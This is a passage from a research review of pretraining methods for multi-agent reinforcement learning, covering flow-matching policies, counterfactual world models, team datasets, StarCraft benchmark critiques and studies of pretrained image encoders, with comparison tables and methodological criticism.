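| HalfCheetah, medium recordings | 5,764.36 | 5,654.21 | 1.9% |

Flow pretraining is ahead in all four cases, but two of the differences are below 2%, which is weak evidence with three training seeds. In another comparison in the same paper, MA-FPPO scores 480.62 on Spread with medium recordings after the same number of steps. This differs from 471.99 by about as much as flow's lead with expert recordings.

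The imitation baseline and the flow-pretrained student also differ in more than the generative loss. The baseline learns only from recorded actions, while the student also learns from rewards through the value networks. Since the online policy drops the random noise, value guidance could account for most or all of the gain. Adding the same guidance to the baseline would help separate its effect from that of the generative loss.

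### Whether the learning curves flatten

On the StarCraft maps 3m and 2s3z, MA-FPPO came within about 0.3 of the nominal maximum return of 20 after only 15 million steps, whatever the quality of the recordings. With returns this close to the maximum, a better starting policy can save training time but can't raise the final return much.

On HalfCheetah, the return had not levelled off at 50 million steps. When Zou and colleagues continued the flow runs to 100 million steps, it rose from 11,713 to 12,149 with good recordings and from 5,764 to 6,745 with medium ones. The increase with medium recordings is about nine times flow's lead over imitation on the same data. The team didn't continue the imitation runs, which might have caught up.

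After 100 million steps, the team that started from medium-quality recordings was still 5,404 points behind the one that started from good ones. A poor start therefore does more than briefly delay learning on this task. The four comparisons with imitation measure performance at a fixed budget, though, so they don't establish that flow pretraining raises asymptotic performance.

### Flow pretraining without value guidance

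A follow-up, *TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), comes closer to testing the generative loss alone because it starts online learning from the flow model itself, without value guidance. It also keeps the ten-step generation process during online learning and adds a little noise at each step. The noise makes the probability of the whole path easy to compute, so PPO can compare paths instead of final actions.

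Their results show that value guidance matters greatly when the data is poor. After pretraining on recordings of random play in Tag, the flow model scored −0.4 on the normalised scale, while a student with value guidance scored 72.7. In World, the scores were 0.2 and 94.4. Flow matching alone reproduces random play, as expected, so the recorded rewards are needed to make such data useful before online learning begins.

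Online learning made up for the weaker start in Tag, where the team pretrained on random play reached 156.7, slightly above the 150.1 of the team pretrained on expert play. It didn't in Spread, where the random-play team scored 24.9 after 50 million steps and the expert-play team scored 110.8. Zou and colleagues say they don't know why teams with weaker starts catch up on some tasks and not on others.

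Pretraining had its largest advantage over learning from scratch on six simulated tasks in which two robot arms, each controlled by its own agent, must move or stack cubes. MAPPO trained from scratch succeeded on none of them. After online learning, a pretrained Gaussian policy averaged a 54.6% success rate, and the flow policy averaged 87.7%.

These figures include the random noise that each policy uses to explore. Without that noise, which is how the robots would normally act, the two pretrained policies ended within 5 percentage points of each other on every task. Both started from the same flow pretraining, so the result concerns the form of the online policy, not the choice between flow and imitation. The tasks may still be solvable without demonstrations despite MAPPO's zeros, because online budgets were only 1 to 5 million steps, and in one of the two simulators the demonstrations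 came from an expert trained with PPO.

Keeping the flow policy online preserves variety. In 64 attempts at one Spread layout, TeamFlowRL covered all three landmarks 63 times, using two different assignments of agents to landmarks. The Gaussian policy also succeeded 63 times but always used the same assignment.

A team can also learn a flow policy from scratch, without recordings. In *Flowing Faster to Coordinate*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-step flow policies online on ten MPE and MuJoCo tasks and report up to 3.4 times the return of their baselines. Whether a generative policy helps is therefore a separate question from whether pretraining helps.

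### Pretraining a model of consequences for independent agents

MA-FPPO uses the same task for pretraining and online learning. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested pretraining that excluded the target task. Its method, CASTLE, is for agents that learn online without a centralised value function, messages or shared network updates. In this setting, it is hard to determine from a low reward whether an agent's own action was bad or a teammate's action was incompatible with it.

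CASTLE pretrains two world models and then freezes them. One is a recurrent model that reconstructs the agent's own observations and predicts its rewards. The other, the semantic-social model, predicts what would follow from each action the agent could take. It gets its training targets from a simulator:

1. Restore a saved state from a recorded game.
2. Make one agent take each of its five possible actions in turn.
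3. For each action, play the next five steps four times, with policies drawn from a population of recorded players controlling all the agents after that first action.
4. Average the outcomes: progress on the task, distances to important objects, events such as interactions between agents, and return.

Each labelled decision therefore takes 100 simulated steps. The alternatives start from the same state, so differences between their outcomes show the effect of the agent's choice more directly than ordinary recordings do. However, the method needs a simulator that can restart from any saved state. Its targets include rewards and hand-chosen measures, so this pretraining isn't purely self-supervised either.

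During online learning, each agent trains its own policy with IPPO. The recurrent model's summary is part of the policy's input, and the predicted consequences adjust the score of each action $k$:

$$\ell_k = \ell_k^{\text{base}} + \alpha_n u_k .$$

Here $u_k$ is a correction that the agent learns to compute from the prediction. Its weight $\alpha_n$ falls from 0.1 to zero over about the first million environment steps. If two actions have equal base scores and their corrections differ by 5, one is initially about 1.65 times as likely as the other. Once the weight reaches zero, the agents continue without the correction until they reach 5 million steps in Tag and Spread, or 10 million in Adversary, where two agents must reach a target without revealing it to an opponent.

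### Results with and without the target task

Martinez and colleagues ran each method with 30 seeds, far more than most studies of this kind. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a reference expert. "Best baseline" is the highest score on each task among six methods that also learn independently.

| Final score | Tag | Spread | Adversary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with a Transformer | 70.8 | 79.6 | 102.9 | 84.5 |
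| Best baseline for each task | 78.1 | 86.1 | 105.5 | – |
| CASTLE, target task excluded | 72.4 | 84.7 | 105.2 | 87.4 |
| CASTLE, random play on target added | 72.2 | 81.5 | 103.4 | 85.7 |
| CASTLE, random and intermediate play added | 88.7 | 92.6 | 105.8 | 95.7 |

With the target task excluded, CASTLE has a higher mean across the three tasks than any baseline, the best of which averages 85.1. But on each task, at least one baseline does as well or better. The paper's conclusion says that this version improves on the decentralised baselines in Spread, but its table contradicts this.

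IPPO with a Transformer is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of pretraining, because CASTLE uses a similar learner. The version without the target task scores about 5 points higher than this baseline in Spread and 2 points higher in Adversary. With 30 seeds, chance would not easily explain either difference. The gain in Tag is too small to distinguish from noise.

When pretraining excluded the target task, the semantic-social model could barely rank actions by their effect on distances in Tag and Spread. Its distance predictions are therefore unlikely to explain the 5-point gain in Spread, which may come from its other predictions or from the recurrent model.

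The mix of recorded players mattered more than including the target task. Adding random play on the target to the pretraining data slightly lowered all three scores. Then also adding play by intermediate players raised them by 16.6 points in Tag, 11.1 in Spread and 2.4 in Adversary. Random partners rarely respond sensibly to what an agent does, so their play contains few examples of the cooperation or pursuit the model has to predict.

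The lead in Tag and Spread lasted for millions of steps after the correction faded out, and keeping it on throughout worked worse. Pretraining can therefore have a lasting effect on what independent agents learn. But the strongest version requires players that have already trained on the target task, and the online budgets don't include that training.

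## How multi-agent work differs from single-agent work, and where it is behind

Most masked methods for teams of agents adapt an idea first tried with single agents. In their February 2025 paper on MA2RL, Feng and colleagues wrote that self-supervised reinforcement learning research had focused mainly on single agents and that team research lagged as a result. They added that recent team research seemed to focus "solely on contrastive self-supervised learning" and neglected generative objectives. Publication dates partly support the first claim, but the second was already wrong when they made it.

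### Testing the claim of a lag

The table pairs an early single-agent example of each objective with an early team example.

| What the network predicts | Single agent | Team | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next action in a recording, from left to right | Decision Transformer, 2021 | MADT, 2021 | None |
| Actions in a partly masked recording | MaskDP, 2022 | MaskMA, 2023 | 1 year |
| Latent features of masked data | MLR, 2022 | M-QMIX, 2023 | 1 year |
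| Which embedding belongs to the masked data | M-CURL, 2020 | MA2CL, 2023 | 3 years |
| The masked observations themselves | MaskDP, 2022 | MA2E, 2025 | 3 years |

According to *Off-the-Grid MARL* (Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues, 2023), the 2021 MADT work pretrained a team of agents on recorded StarCraft battles and then fine-tuned it online. MA-FPPO used the same two steps five years later. MADT now appears mostly as a baseline.

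Contrastive learning was only one of several objectives in team research before 2025. MA2CL is contrastive, but MAJOR and M-QMIX predict latent features, MaskMA imitates recorded actions and MARIE reconstructs observations. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability* reconstructed another agent's observations and actions as early as 2020. Feng and colleagues themselves cite MaskMA and work that predicts agents' future locations and observations. They would have been right to make the narrower claim that hardly anyone had trained a team's network to reconstruct masked observations, which MA2E also did in 2025.

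By late 2026, multi-agent research had generative methods based on masking, diffusion and flow matching. Researchers also continue to develop contrastive methods, such as SCALE-COMM (Abouelyazid and Hammad, May 2026).

Ideas still move mostly from single-agent to multi-agent work. Kaplowitz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that applications of joint-embedding prediction had mainly involved single agents. They also trace most multi-agent world models to single-agent designs, with MAMBA (2022) and DMAWM coming from the Dreamer family and MATWM from STORM.

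Multi-agent work is further behind in the variety of its pretraining data and tests. In single-agent work, RePreM pretrained one encoder on 24 Atari games, and masked pretraining has helped control a real drone and robot arm. In multi-agent work, MaskMA pretrained on 11 maps of one game, and almost all the evidence for masked methods comes from simulators, usually with compact numerical observations instead of images.

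### Scarce and narrow recordings

Single-agent researchers can pretrain on large public collections such as D4RL and RL Unplugged. Before 2023, researchers studying teams of agents usually recorded their own data. Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues think this shortage of shared data, along with technical problems such as the large number of joint actions, slowed progress on learning from recorded team play.

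OG-MARL is a public collection of recordings of teams playing games and performing other tasks. It covers teams of 2 to 27 agents, whereas most earlier studies had fewer than 8, and includes some games with image observations. For most tasks, the recordings come from three separately trained groups of agents, with a little random noise added to their actions, and are sorted into good, medium and poor datasets. Almost all the players were therefore trained by reinforcement learning. The main exception is a small set of recordings of people playing a game about knights, archers and zombies.

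Sharing data did not become standard practice immediately. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 13 papers and found that ten generated at least some of their own data. Only three reported how widely the returns in their data varied. The researchers converted 88 datasets to a common format, but these come from five simulators, and only two are from SMACv2. OG-MARL's datasets for the StarCraft map 2s3z each have about a million time steps, compared with ten million per Atari game in RePreM's largest experiment.

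The number of steps can also overstate how much a dataset contains. The same researchers measured variety as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of distinct pairs of state and joint action}}{\text{total number of pairs}} .$$

One comparison used two "medium" datasets for 5m_vs_6m from different sources, each cut to about 140,000 steps, with the same average return and almost the same spread. Coverage was 0.83 in one and 0.10 in the other, or roughly 112,000 distinct pairs against 14,000. The same algorithm performed very differently on the two. A masked model trained on the repetitive dataset could fill many gaps by remembering a nearly identical battle, so a low reconstruction error there would mean little.

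*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, likewise warns that many team datasets come from hand-designed or unchanging policies and may miss important kinds of coordination. Richer sources include *Hokoff*, which has team recordings from the commercial game Honor of Kings, and *StarCraft II Unplugged*, which draws on millions of games between people. But in an ordinary StarCraft game each player commands a whole army, so the StarCraft recordings don't show separate agents acting on separate observations.

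Comparisons on shared data have become easier. *Oryx* (2025) tested a sequence model on datasets from many earlier papers, all available through OG-MARL. The model matched or beat the best previous result on 34 of the datasets (79%).

### Changing partners and changing teams

Recorded data can become outdated in any reinforcement learning, because a better policy reaches new situations. In a team, the apparent rules of the environment change too. If teammates act on the state $s$, the next state $s'$ from agent $i$'s point of view follows

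$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) ,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The game fixes $T$, but $\pi_{-i}$ changes as the teammates learn. In the MA-JEPA example of two marines, A and B, who can kill an enemy only together, a model trained when B joined in half the time becomes badly wrong once B joins in 90% of the time, although the game hasn't changed.

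Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, studied a related problem in which each agent learns the best response to its teammates' recorded actions. For example, suppose two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, and the team's reward is $xy$. In the recordings, $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.5$. The first agent's best response to the recorded $y$ is $x = -1$, and the second's best response to the recorded $x$ is $y = 1$. Each expects a reward of 0.5, but together they get −1, the worst possible result.

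Masked models are only partly vulnerable to this. If agent A sees an enemy two squares east of agent B, the enemy's position relative to B follows from geometry, whatever B learns. But a guess about an unseen teammate depends on that teammate's habits and can become outdated if those habits change. This may be one reason MA2E did better when its autoencoder kept training during reinforcement learning.

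Recordings are harder to combine when team sizes and action sets vary. Networks that process each entity separately, such as MaskMA and MA2RL, can handle this variation, but they can't fix recordings that are incompatible for other reasons. For example, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) found that two research groups' datasets for the same StarCraft map, 5m_vs_6m, are incompatible because the groups used different versions of the test environment.

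Multi-agent models also tend to be small. MA2E has fewer than a million parameters, while BERT-Large has about 340 million. It is unclear how much their size limits multi-agent research. Compact observations may not need a large network, and a larger one might memorise the narrow datasets available.

### What teams offer that single agents lack

Agents in a team observe the same scene at the same moment from different places. When a crate blocks a lone robot's camera, there may be no record of what is behind it. A teammate on the other side can record the missing view, which then becomes a training target. The gaps in each agent's view also serve as masks, and they are the same kind of gaps the agents will face when they act.

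MA2CL and MA2E could be trained without a simulator, because real robots can each store their own observations and combine them after an exercise. MA2RL's target is the true state, which is much harder to obtain outside a simulator. Single-agent training can also use the true state, as the drone and the walking robot in earlier experiments had teachers with privileged information.

It is unclear how much the extra information helps. Ellis and colleagues found that MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO on SMACv2, even though only MAPPO's value function receives global information. The full state could still be useful as a prediction target, but having it during training doesn't guarantee better agents.

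### Winning StarCraft battles without observing them

If a battle always starts the same way and its rules involve no chance, a team can win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this. They trained "open-loop" policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, and compared them with ordinary policies. They used MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that MAPPO's open-loop policy hadn't completely solved. Both algorithms could still use the full state during training.

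| Result of the open-loop policies | Examples |
|---|---|
| As good as ordinary MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Clearly worse than ordinary policies, but still often winning | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| No learning with MAPPO, good results with QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg |
| No good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, corridor |

In a second experiment, they masked every feature of the state and observations and trained a network to predict the team values of a trained QMIX policy from the time step alone. The error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%.

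These results strengthen the concern that a masked model such as MA2E could memorise where teammates usually stand instead of inferring it, at least on maps like 2s3z. Evidence from maps where open-loop policies fail is stronger. MA2E had its largest gains on two such maps, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. Open-loop policies also fail on three of the four maps on which Feng and colleagues trained and tested MA2RL one map at a time, but on only one of MA-JEPA's eight maps.

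The criticism matters less for claims about sample efficiency, because a method that finds a winning sequence of actions sooner has still learned faster. SMACv2 randomizes teams and starting positions so that a memorized sequence no longer works, and the open-loop policy failed on every map there. MA2E's smaller gains on SMACv2 are consistent with some reliance on memorized sequences, though the MA2E paper gives other explanations.

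Ellis and colleagues also complain that SMAC hides little that is important. Units can see farther than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so an agent can usually find a target without help. Random starts don't fully solve this, so SMACv2 adds a test called the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each of the other agents gets one random draw, with probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. The environment also no longer shows agents which attacks are possible, since that would reveal the hidden enemies.

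With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps at $p = 1$ but struggled at $p = 0$. Results at $p = 0.5$ were almost as poor as at $p = 0$. The $p = 0$ setting would be a good test for masked reconstruction, because an agent often has to infer an enemy's position from how its teammates move and shoot.

### Weak baselines

Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues examined five prominent papers on learning from recorded team play, including the one that introduced MADT. No StarCraft map appeared in all five. Each paper compared its method with a multi-agent version of CQL, but the versions differed, and the choice of version alone could change the result. Adding CQL to one base algorithm worked much better than adding it to another on the map 8m, but worse on 5m_vs_6m.

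The researchers then trained simple baselines on the original datasets wherever they could obtain them:

1. For discrete actions, they used plain imitation and independent Q-learning with CQL.
2. For continuous actions, they used two versions of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, with an added imitation term or CQL.
3. They kept the settings fixed across the maps of each simulator and ran each baseline ten times.
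4. They compared the final returns with the best figures in the original papers, using a statistical test.

The better of their two baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. This somewhat favors the baselines, because the better one is chosen separately for each dataset and differences too small to detect count as matches. Still, it is strong evidence that much of the reported progress came from weak comparisons.

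Four of the five papers don't involve pretraining, so this result isn't direct evidence about whether masking works. It does suggest that MA2CL's gains over MAPPO, the method it builds on, are more informative than MaskMA's lead over MADT, because MaskMA and MADT also differ in architecture and in how they handle actions. Plain imitation is an essential baseline for skill methods such as HiSSD.

Results also depend on when training stops. On one dataset for 8m, QMIX with CQL did better than imitation after 25,000 updates but worse after 50,000. HiSSD's main results report the best policy from a training run, which would hide any such decline. Someone who has only recordings couldn't identify the best policy without testing candidates in the real environment.

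Single-agent research has had the same problem. A rerun of the simple RvS baseline erased most of MTM's lead over it, and Li and colleagues found that image augmentation alone beat most self-supervised losses. But their study compared 19 variants on the same agent, while the closest multi-agent equivalent, Huh and Mohapatra's ablation, covers only the losses within one method.

### Masked pretraining for road traffic

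Researchers have used generative masked pretraining on recordings of many interacting agents since at least 2023, to predict the paths of cars and pedestrians. *Traj-MAE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pretrained one encoder on past paths and another on road maps, then fine-tuned both to predict future paths. During pretraining, it masked parts of paths across time and across neighbouring road users, so the network had to use both a road user's own movement and that of its neighbours. Masking 50–60% worked well.

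On Argoverse, a dataset of 333,000 driving sequences, Traj-MAE's average error for the best of six predicted paths was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the baseline model. On a second dataset, the collision rate between different cars' predicted paths fell from 4.3% to 2.1%. Traj-MAE also has an extra map encoder, but Chen and colleagues found that adding it without pretraining made little difference.

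*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, criticises Traj-MAE for paying too little attention to how cars relate to the road during pretraining. *Forecast-MAE* (Cheng, Mei and Liu, 2023) instead reconstructs road users' paths and lanes together. It hides about half of the lane segments and either the past or the future path of each road user, since hiding both paths would leave only a single position to work from. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the reconstructed past paths, future paths and lanes. Cheng and colleagues used 250,000 scenarios from Argoverse 2 and report much better forecasts than without pretraining. They note that scaling up is hard because the data needs annotated tracks and detailed maps.

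Forecasting avoids several difficulties of team learning. The drivers are real people with varied habits, and they don't change their behaviour as the model trains. The model never has to choose an action or learn from a reward. It can predict what a driver will probably do, but the recordings don't show how the other drivers would have reacted if that driver had braked. These results show that masked models can learn how agents move in relation to one another, but not that the resulting encoder would help a team learn to cooperate.

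### Reaching goals without a designed reward

Self-supervised learning can also take over the role of the reward. In Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, the user specifies a goal for the whole team, such as reducing the enemies' total health to zero. The method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), uses no masking and has no pretraining phase. One encoder, $\phi$, processes an agent's observation and action, another, $\psi$, processes a goal, and their closeness gives a score:

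$$f(o, a, g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert .$$

Suppose that 20 steps after an agent attacks, the enemies' total health is 30. Training treats 30 as the goal that the attack led to, so even lost battles provide useful data. Outcomes from elsewhere in the data serve as negative examples. The main part of the loss is InfoNCE, with $f$ as the similarity score, and a mirrored term matches each outcome to the right observation and action. After enough training, $e^f$ is proportional to the discounted probability of reaching the goal, so $f$ can replace an action-value function. Each agent learns to choose actions that score highly for the real goal.

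On five maps in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC, ICRL's best win rates ranged from 84% to 100%. MAPPO reached 36% on the easiest map and never won on the others, and IPPO never won on any map. However, these baselines received a reward only for winning, without SMAC's usual rewards for damage and kills. ICRL also learned from intermediate levels of enemy health, which contain much of the same information as the missing rewards. Nimonkar and colleagues got even better results on 2s3z using the full observations as the goal instead of total health, but those observations still include enemy health.

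Reusing past outcomes as goals doesn't explain the whole result. After 8 million steps on 2s3z, ICRL won 82% of battles, while the best of four other methods that also reuse outcomes won 38%. On SMACv2, ICRL learned faster than MAPPO, but MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate in battles with 5 agents, while ICRL did better with 10. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that random starts help reward-driven agents explore.

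They also found that dividing control of one robot among several agents can make learning easier. With a separate agent for each limb, a simulated humanoid spent 3.4 of 1,000 steps at its goal, compared with 0.2 when one agent controlled the whole body. A four-legged robot did slightly better with divided control (271 steps against 235), but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. A simulated cheetah did equally well either way. Each agent has fewer joints to control, which can make up for the difficulty of coordinating with the others.

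## What the experiments show about final performance and generalisation

Nearly every method in the preceding sections learned faster than its baseline on at least some tasks. Most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes it much harder to tell whether any of the methods reached better final performance or performed better in situations missing from training.

### Three invented learning curves

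Suppose team A's win rate rises steadily to 70% over 2 million steps and then stays there. Team B also levels off at 70%, but takes 3.5 million steps. Team C levels off at 84% after 4.2 million.

| Win rate | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 million steps | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| After 5 million steps | 70% | 70% | 84% |

At 2 million steps, A leads B by 30 points, and a researcher who stops there may conclude that A's method is lastingly better. By 5 million steps that lead is gone, and C, which looked exactly like B at 2 million, is ahead of both. MA2E's main comparison with QMIX on 3s_vs_5z resembles the comparison at 2 million steps.

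Papers often call the last point on a curve "final performance" whether or not the curve has levelled off. Even a flat curve can still rise with more training. QMIX won no games on the corridor map in MA-JEPA's short runs, but it solves that map when trained for longer.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate learning speed from final performance by counting the steps each run needs to reach 90% of its own best return. This works only when the runs are long enough. With runs of 5 million steps, the measure correctly shows that teams A and B reach the same final level at different speeds, with A needing 1.8 million steps and B 3.15 million. But if training stops at 2 million steps, B's best is only 40%, and both teams pass 90% of their own best at 1.8 million steps. The measure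 then wrongly shows equal speeds and different final levels.

Missing information is one clear way a representation can limit an agent's final performance. Echchahed and Castro point out that too much information in a representation can slow learning, but too little prevents the agent from ever reaching the best policy. A frozen encoder that misses a small but important object therefore lowers the best performance the agent can reach. An encoder that keeps training can in principle recover the missing detail, so pretraining should mostly save time. In practice, a poor start can hold a team of agents back for a very long time, as MA-FPPO's HalfCheetah runs showed.

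### What a sound test needs

A convincing claim about final performance needs at least five things:

1. Both methods train until their curves flatten. Extending only the new method's runs doesn't help, because the baseline might have caught up.
2. Both methods get the same total data and computation, including what pretraining used. If one encoder serves $K$ tasks, a fair count of the steps per task is $n_{\text{pre}}/K + n_{\text{RL}}$. For example, 10 million recorded steps shared among 50 games add 200,000 steps to each game.
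3. The baseline that learns from scratch is as well tuned as the new method.
4. There are enough runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/n}$. That is 8.2 points with three runs and 2.6 with thirty.
5. An ablation changes the objective and nothing else. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025), in *Simple, Good, Fast*, did this with a small world model for Atari. They set the weight of its latent-prediction loss to zero and left the rest of the model alone, and performance dropped clearly in four of the five games they tried.

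Comparing methods by training steps can also give a different result from comparing them by computing time. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, measured both for image encoders. A frozen encoder only needs to encode each image once, which cut the time for an imitation-learning update on a simulated robot hand from 0.263 to 0.003 seconds. But the pretrained encoders were larger, so running the policy for one episode took 2.66 seconds instead of 1.61. In reinforcement learning, where the agent acts and learns in turn, the frozen encoders were faster with PPO but slower with DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ.

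### A stronger baseline removes most of the gap

Early papers on frozen, pretrained image encoders reported faster learning, a higher final level or both. Hansen and colleagues repeated their experiments with a better baseline. They used three published encoders:

- PVR, trained with a contrastive loss on photographs from ImageNet
- R3M, trained with several losses on first-person video
- MVP, a masked autoencoder trained on 700,000 frames of people handling objects

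Hansen and colleagues compared pretrained encoders with a baseline, a small convolutional network that learned from scratch with random image shifts. They used 17 tasks, including two on a real robot arm, and trained the policies by imitation, PPO or DrQ-v2. They kept the original papers' settings, which if anything favours the pretrained encoders. The baseline was competitive with the pretrained encoders in most cases, and no encoder was consistently the best.

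The clearest numbers come from the simulated hand, where each policy imitated 100 demonstrations per task:

| Success rate | Frozen encoder | Trained on the task | Trained on the task with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP (masked autoencoder) | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| No pretraining | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

Frozen R3M beats the baseline without random shifts by almost 45 points, but the one with them by less than one point. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about augmentation when they compared self-supervised losses. The table also provides some evidence for pretraining, though, because R3M with both fine-tuning and random shifts scored 17 points higher than the best agent without pretraining. These results come from imitation learning on a small set of demonstrations, so they show what pretraining adds when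 data is scarce, not where performance would level off under reinforcement learning.

MVP, the masked autoencoder, came last among the three encoders, and fine-tuning made it worse. Masking may not be the cause, because MVP also used different training images from the other two and a Transformer instead of a convolutional network. Hansen and colleagues suspect that Transformers are harder to fine-tune.

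They also tested the policies, without further training, in scenes with changed colours or moving video backgrounds. In the recoloured scenes, a baseline trained on images with random colour changes scored 53.1 out of 100, compared with 37.2 for the best pretrained encoder. With video backgrounds, a baseline trained on images blended with unrelated pictures scored 46.6, compared with 9.2 for the best pretrained encoder. Each augmentation worked best on the kind of change it resembled, so part of the baselines' advantage comes from training on changes similar to those in the test.

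### Comparing objectives on the same data

To compare objectives fairly, the encoders need the same architecture and the same training data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set up such a comparison on Atari:

1. They took 200,000 steps from each of 50 games, recorded while an agent was learning to play.
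2. They pretrained the same large convolutional network on this data with each objective in turn.
3. They froze the network and trained new output layers for one game at a time, either by imitating 50,000 frames of skilled play or with 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning.
4. They tested the results on the same 50 games, on 10 new games of similar types, and on 5 games of quite different types, such as arithmetic puzzles and colour matching.

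Two of the objectives use masking. An ordinary masked autoencoder hides 90% of one image's convolutional features. SiamMAE hides 95% of the features of a frame one to three steps in the future and reconstructs that frame using the complete current frame. The table compares them with four other encoders. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a reference agent.

| Frozen encoder | Imitation: same games | Imitation: similar | Imitation: different | RL: same games | RL: similar | RL: different |
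|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.264 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.041 |
| SiamMAE | 0.221 | 0.144 | 0.496 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| Contrastive, matching a later frame | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.537 | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.532 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Offline Q-learning (CQL) | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.073 |

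The ordinary masked autoencoder was the worst or second-worst pretraining objective in all six tests. SiamMAE beat it every time, which is good evidence that predicting across time matters more than masking itself. Bredis and colleagues' results with next-embedding prediction support the same conclusion.

Kim and colleagues conclude that objectives based on images and video help in all kinds of games, while those based on actions and rewards help mainly in games like the ones in the pretraining data. Their scores only partly support this. CQL, which learns from rewards, was best on familiar games and much weaker on the most unfamiliar ones. With reinforcement learning, it was also best on similar new games. But inverse dynamics, which learns from actions, was among the best on the most unfamiliar games in both settings.

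The results for those games also rest on little evidence. In Klax, no method reached 4% of the reference score, and in Othello every method, including the encoder with random weights, beat the reference. The differences between methods come mostly from the other three games.

Masking worked relatively well in games with large objects and poorly in games with tiny ones, probably because a mask can hide a small object completely. Krohn and colleagues had designed MSDP's masking to avoid this problem. When the pretraining data came only from the later, more skilled part of the recorded play, the encoders did better on familiar games but generally did worse on the most unfamiliar ones. Skilled Atari play is repetitive, so recordings of it cover fewer situations.

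These experiments can't show final performance. They ran for 50,000 steps, half the budget of the usual Atari benchmark, and most of the reinforcement-learning scores are below a fifth of the reference agent's. The encoders that learned across time slightly outperformed networks trained from scratch, but they stayed frozen, and with only three runs per game the difference could be due to chance.

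### World models and unfamiliar scenes

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used much longer runs. They took two methods that learn a world model, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and replaced most of the image encoder in each with a frozen pretrained network. The pretrained networks included CLIP, which learns to match images to captions, DINOv2, a large self-supervised model, and VC-1, a masked autoencoder trained on 5.6 million varied images. Agents trained for 3 million steps on five Control Suite tasks, and for 5 million on four robot-arm tasks and one navigation task, with four to six runs each.

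Agents with encoders trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pretrained encoders. Even pretraining an autoencoder on images from the same task didn't help. To test generalisation, the researchers held back 20% of the variations in each task, such as colours, sizes and object types, and trained on the rest. The encoder trained from scratch again did best on average. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did well in both the Control Suite and the robot-arm tasks, whereas masked autoencoding did poorly on Atari. VC-1's varied training images may explain its results, since encoders pretrained on more diverse data generally did better on the held-back variations.

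To find the cause, Schneider and colleagues measured how well each agent's world model predicted rewards and future states on a pendulum task. Larger reward errors correlated with worse task performance (−0.66), while errors in predicting the next state correlated with it only weakly (−0.22). The pretrained encoders were not trained to represent reward, so they may leave out or obscure the information it depends on.

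The experiment changes more than the encoder, though. In DreamerV3, the from-scratch agent reconstructs the image, while the agent with a pretrained network reconstructs that network's output. The from-scratch agents also use smaller images, mostly to reduce computation.

A year later, Jones and colleagues argued that this study's test scenes were too similar to its training scenes, because the agents had already trained on 80% of the colours and sizes. In their own tests, also with DreamerV3, they changed things that had stayed constant throughout training. A robot arm had to pick up unfamiliar objects from a table with a new surface, and a car trained in sunshine had to drive in fog, rain or darkness. They tested CLIP and DINOv2, neither of which is a masked autoencoder. They tried each encoder frozen, with the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and fully fine-tuned.

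The experiments confirmed the finding about speed. On the driving task, the median run took 193,000 steps to reach 90% of its own best return when trained from scratch and 218,000 with frozen DINOv2. On the table-top task, it took 729,000 steps from scratch and 559,000 with DINOv2. The ranges mostly overlapped, and none of the differences between learning curves was statistically significant.

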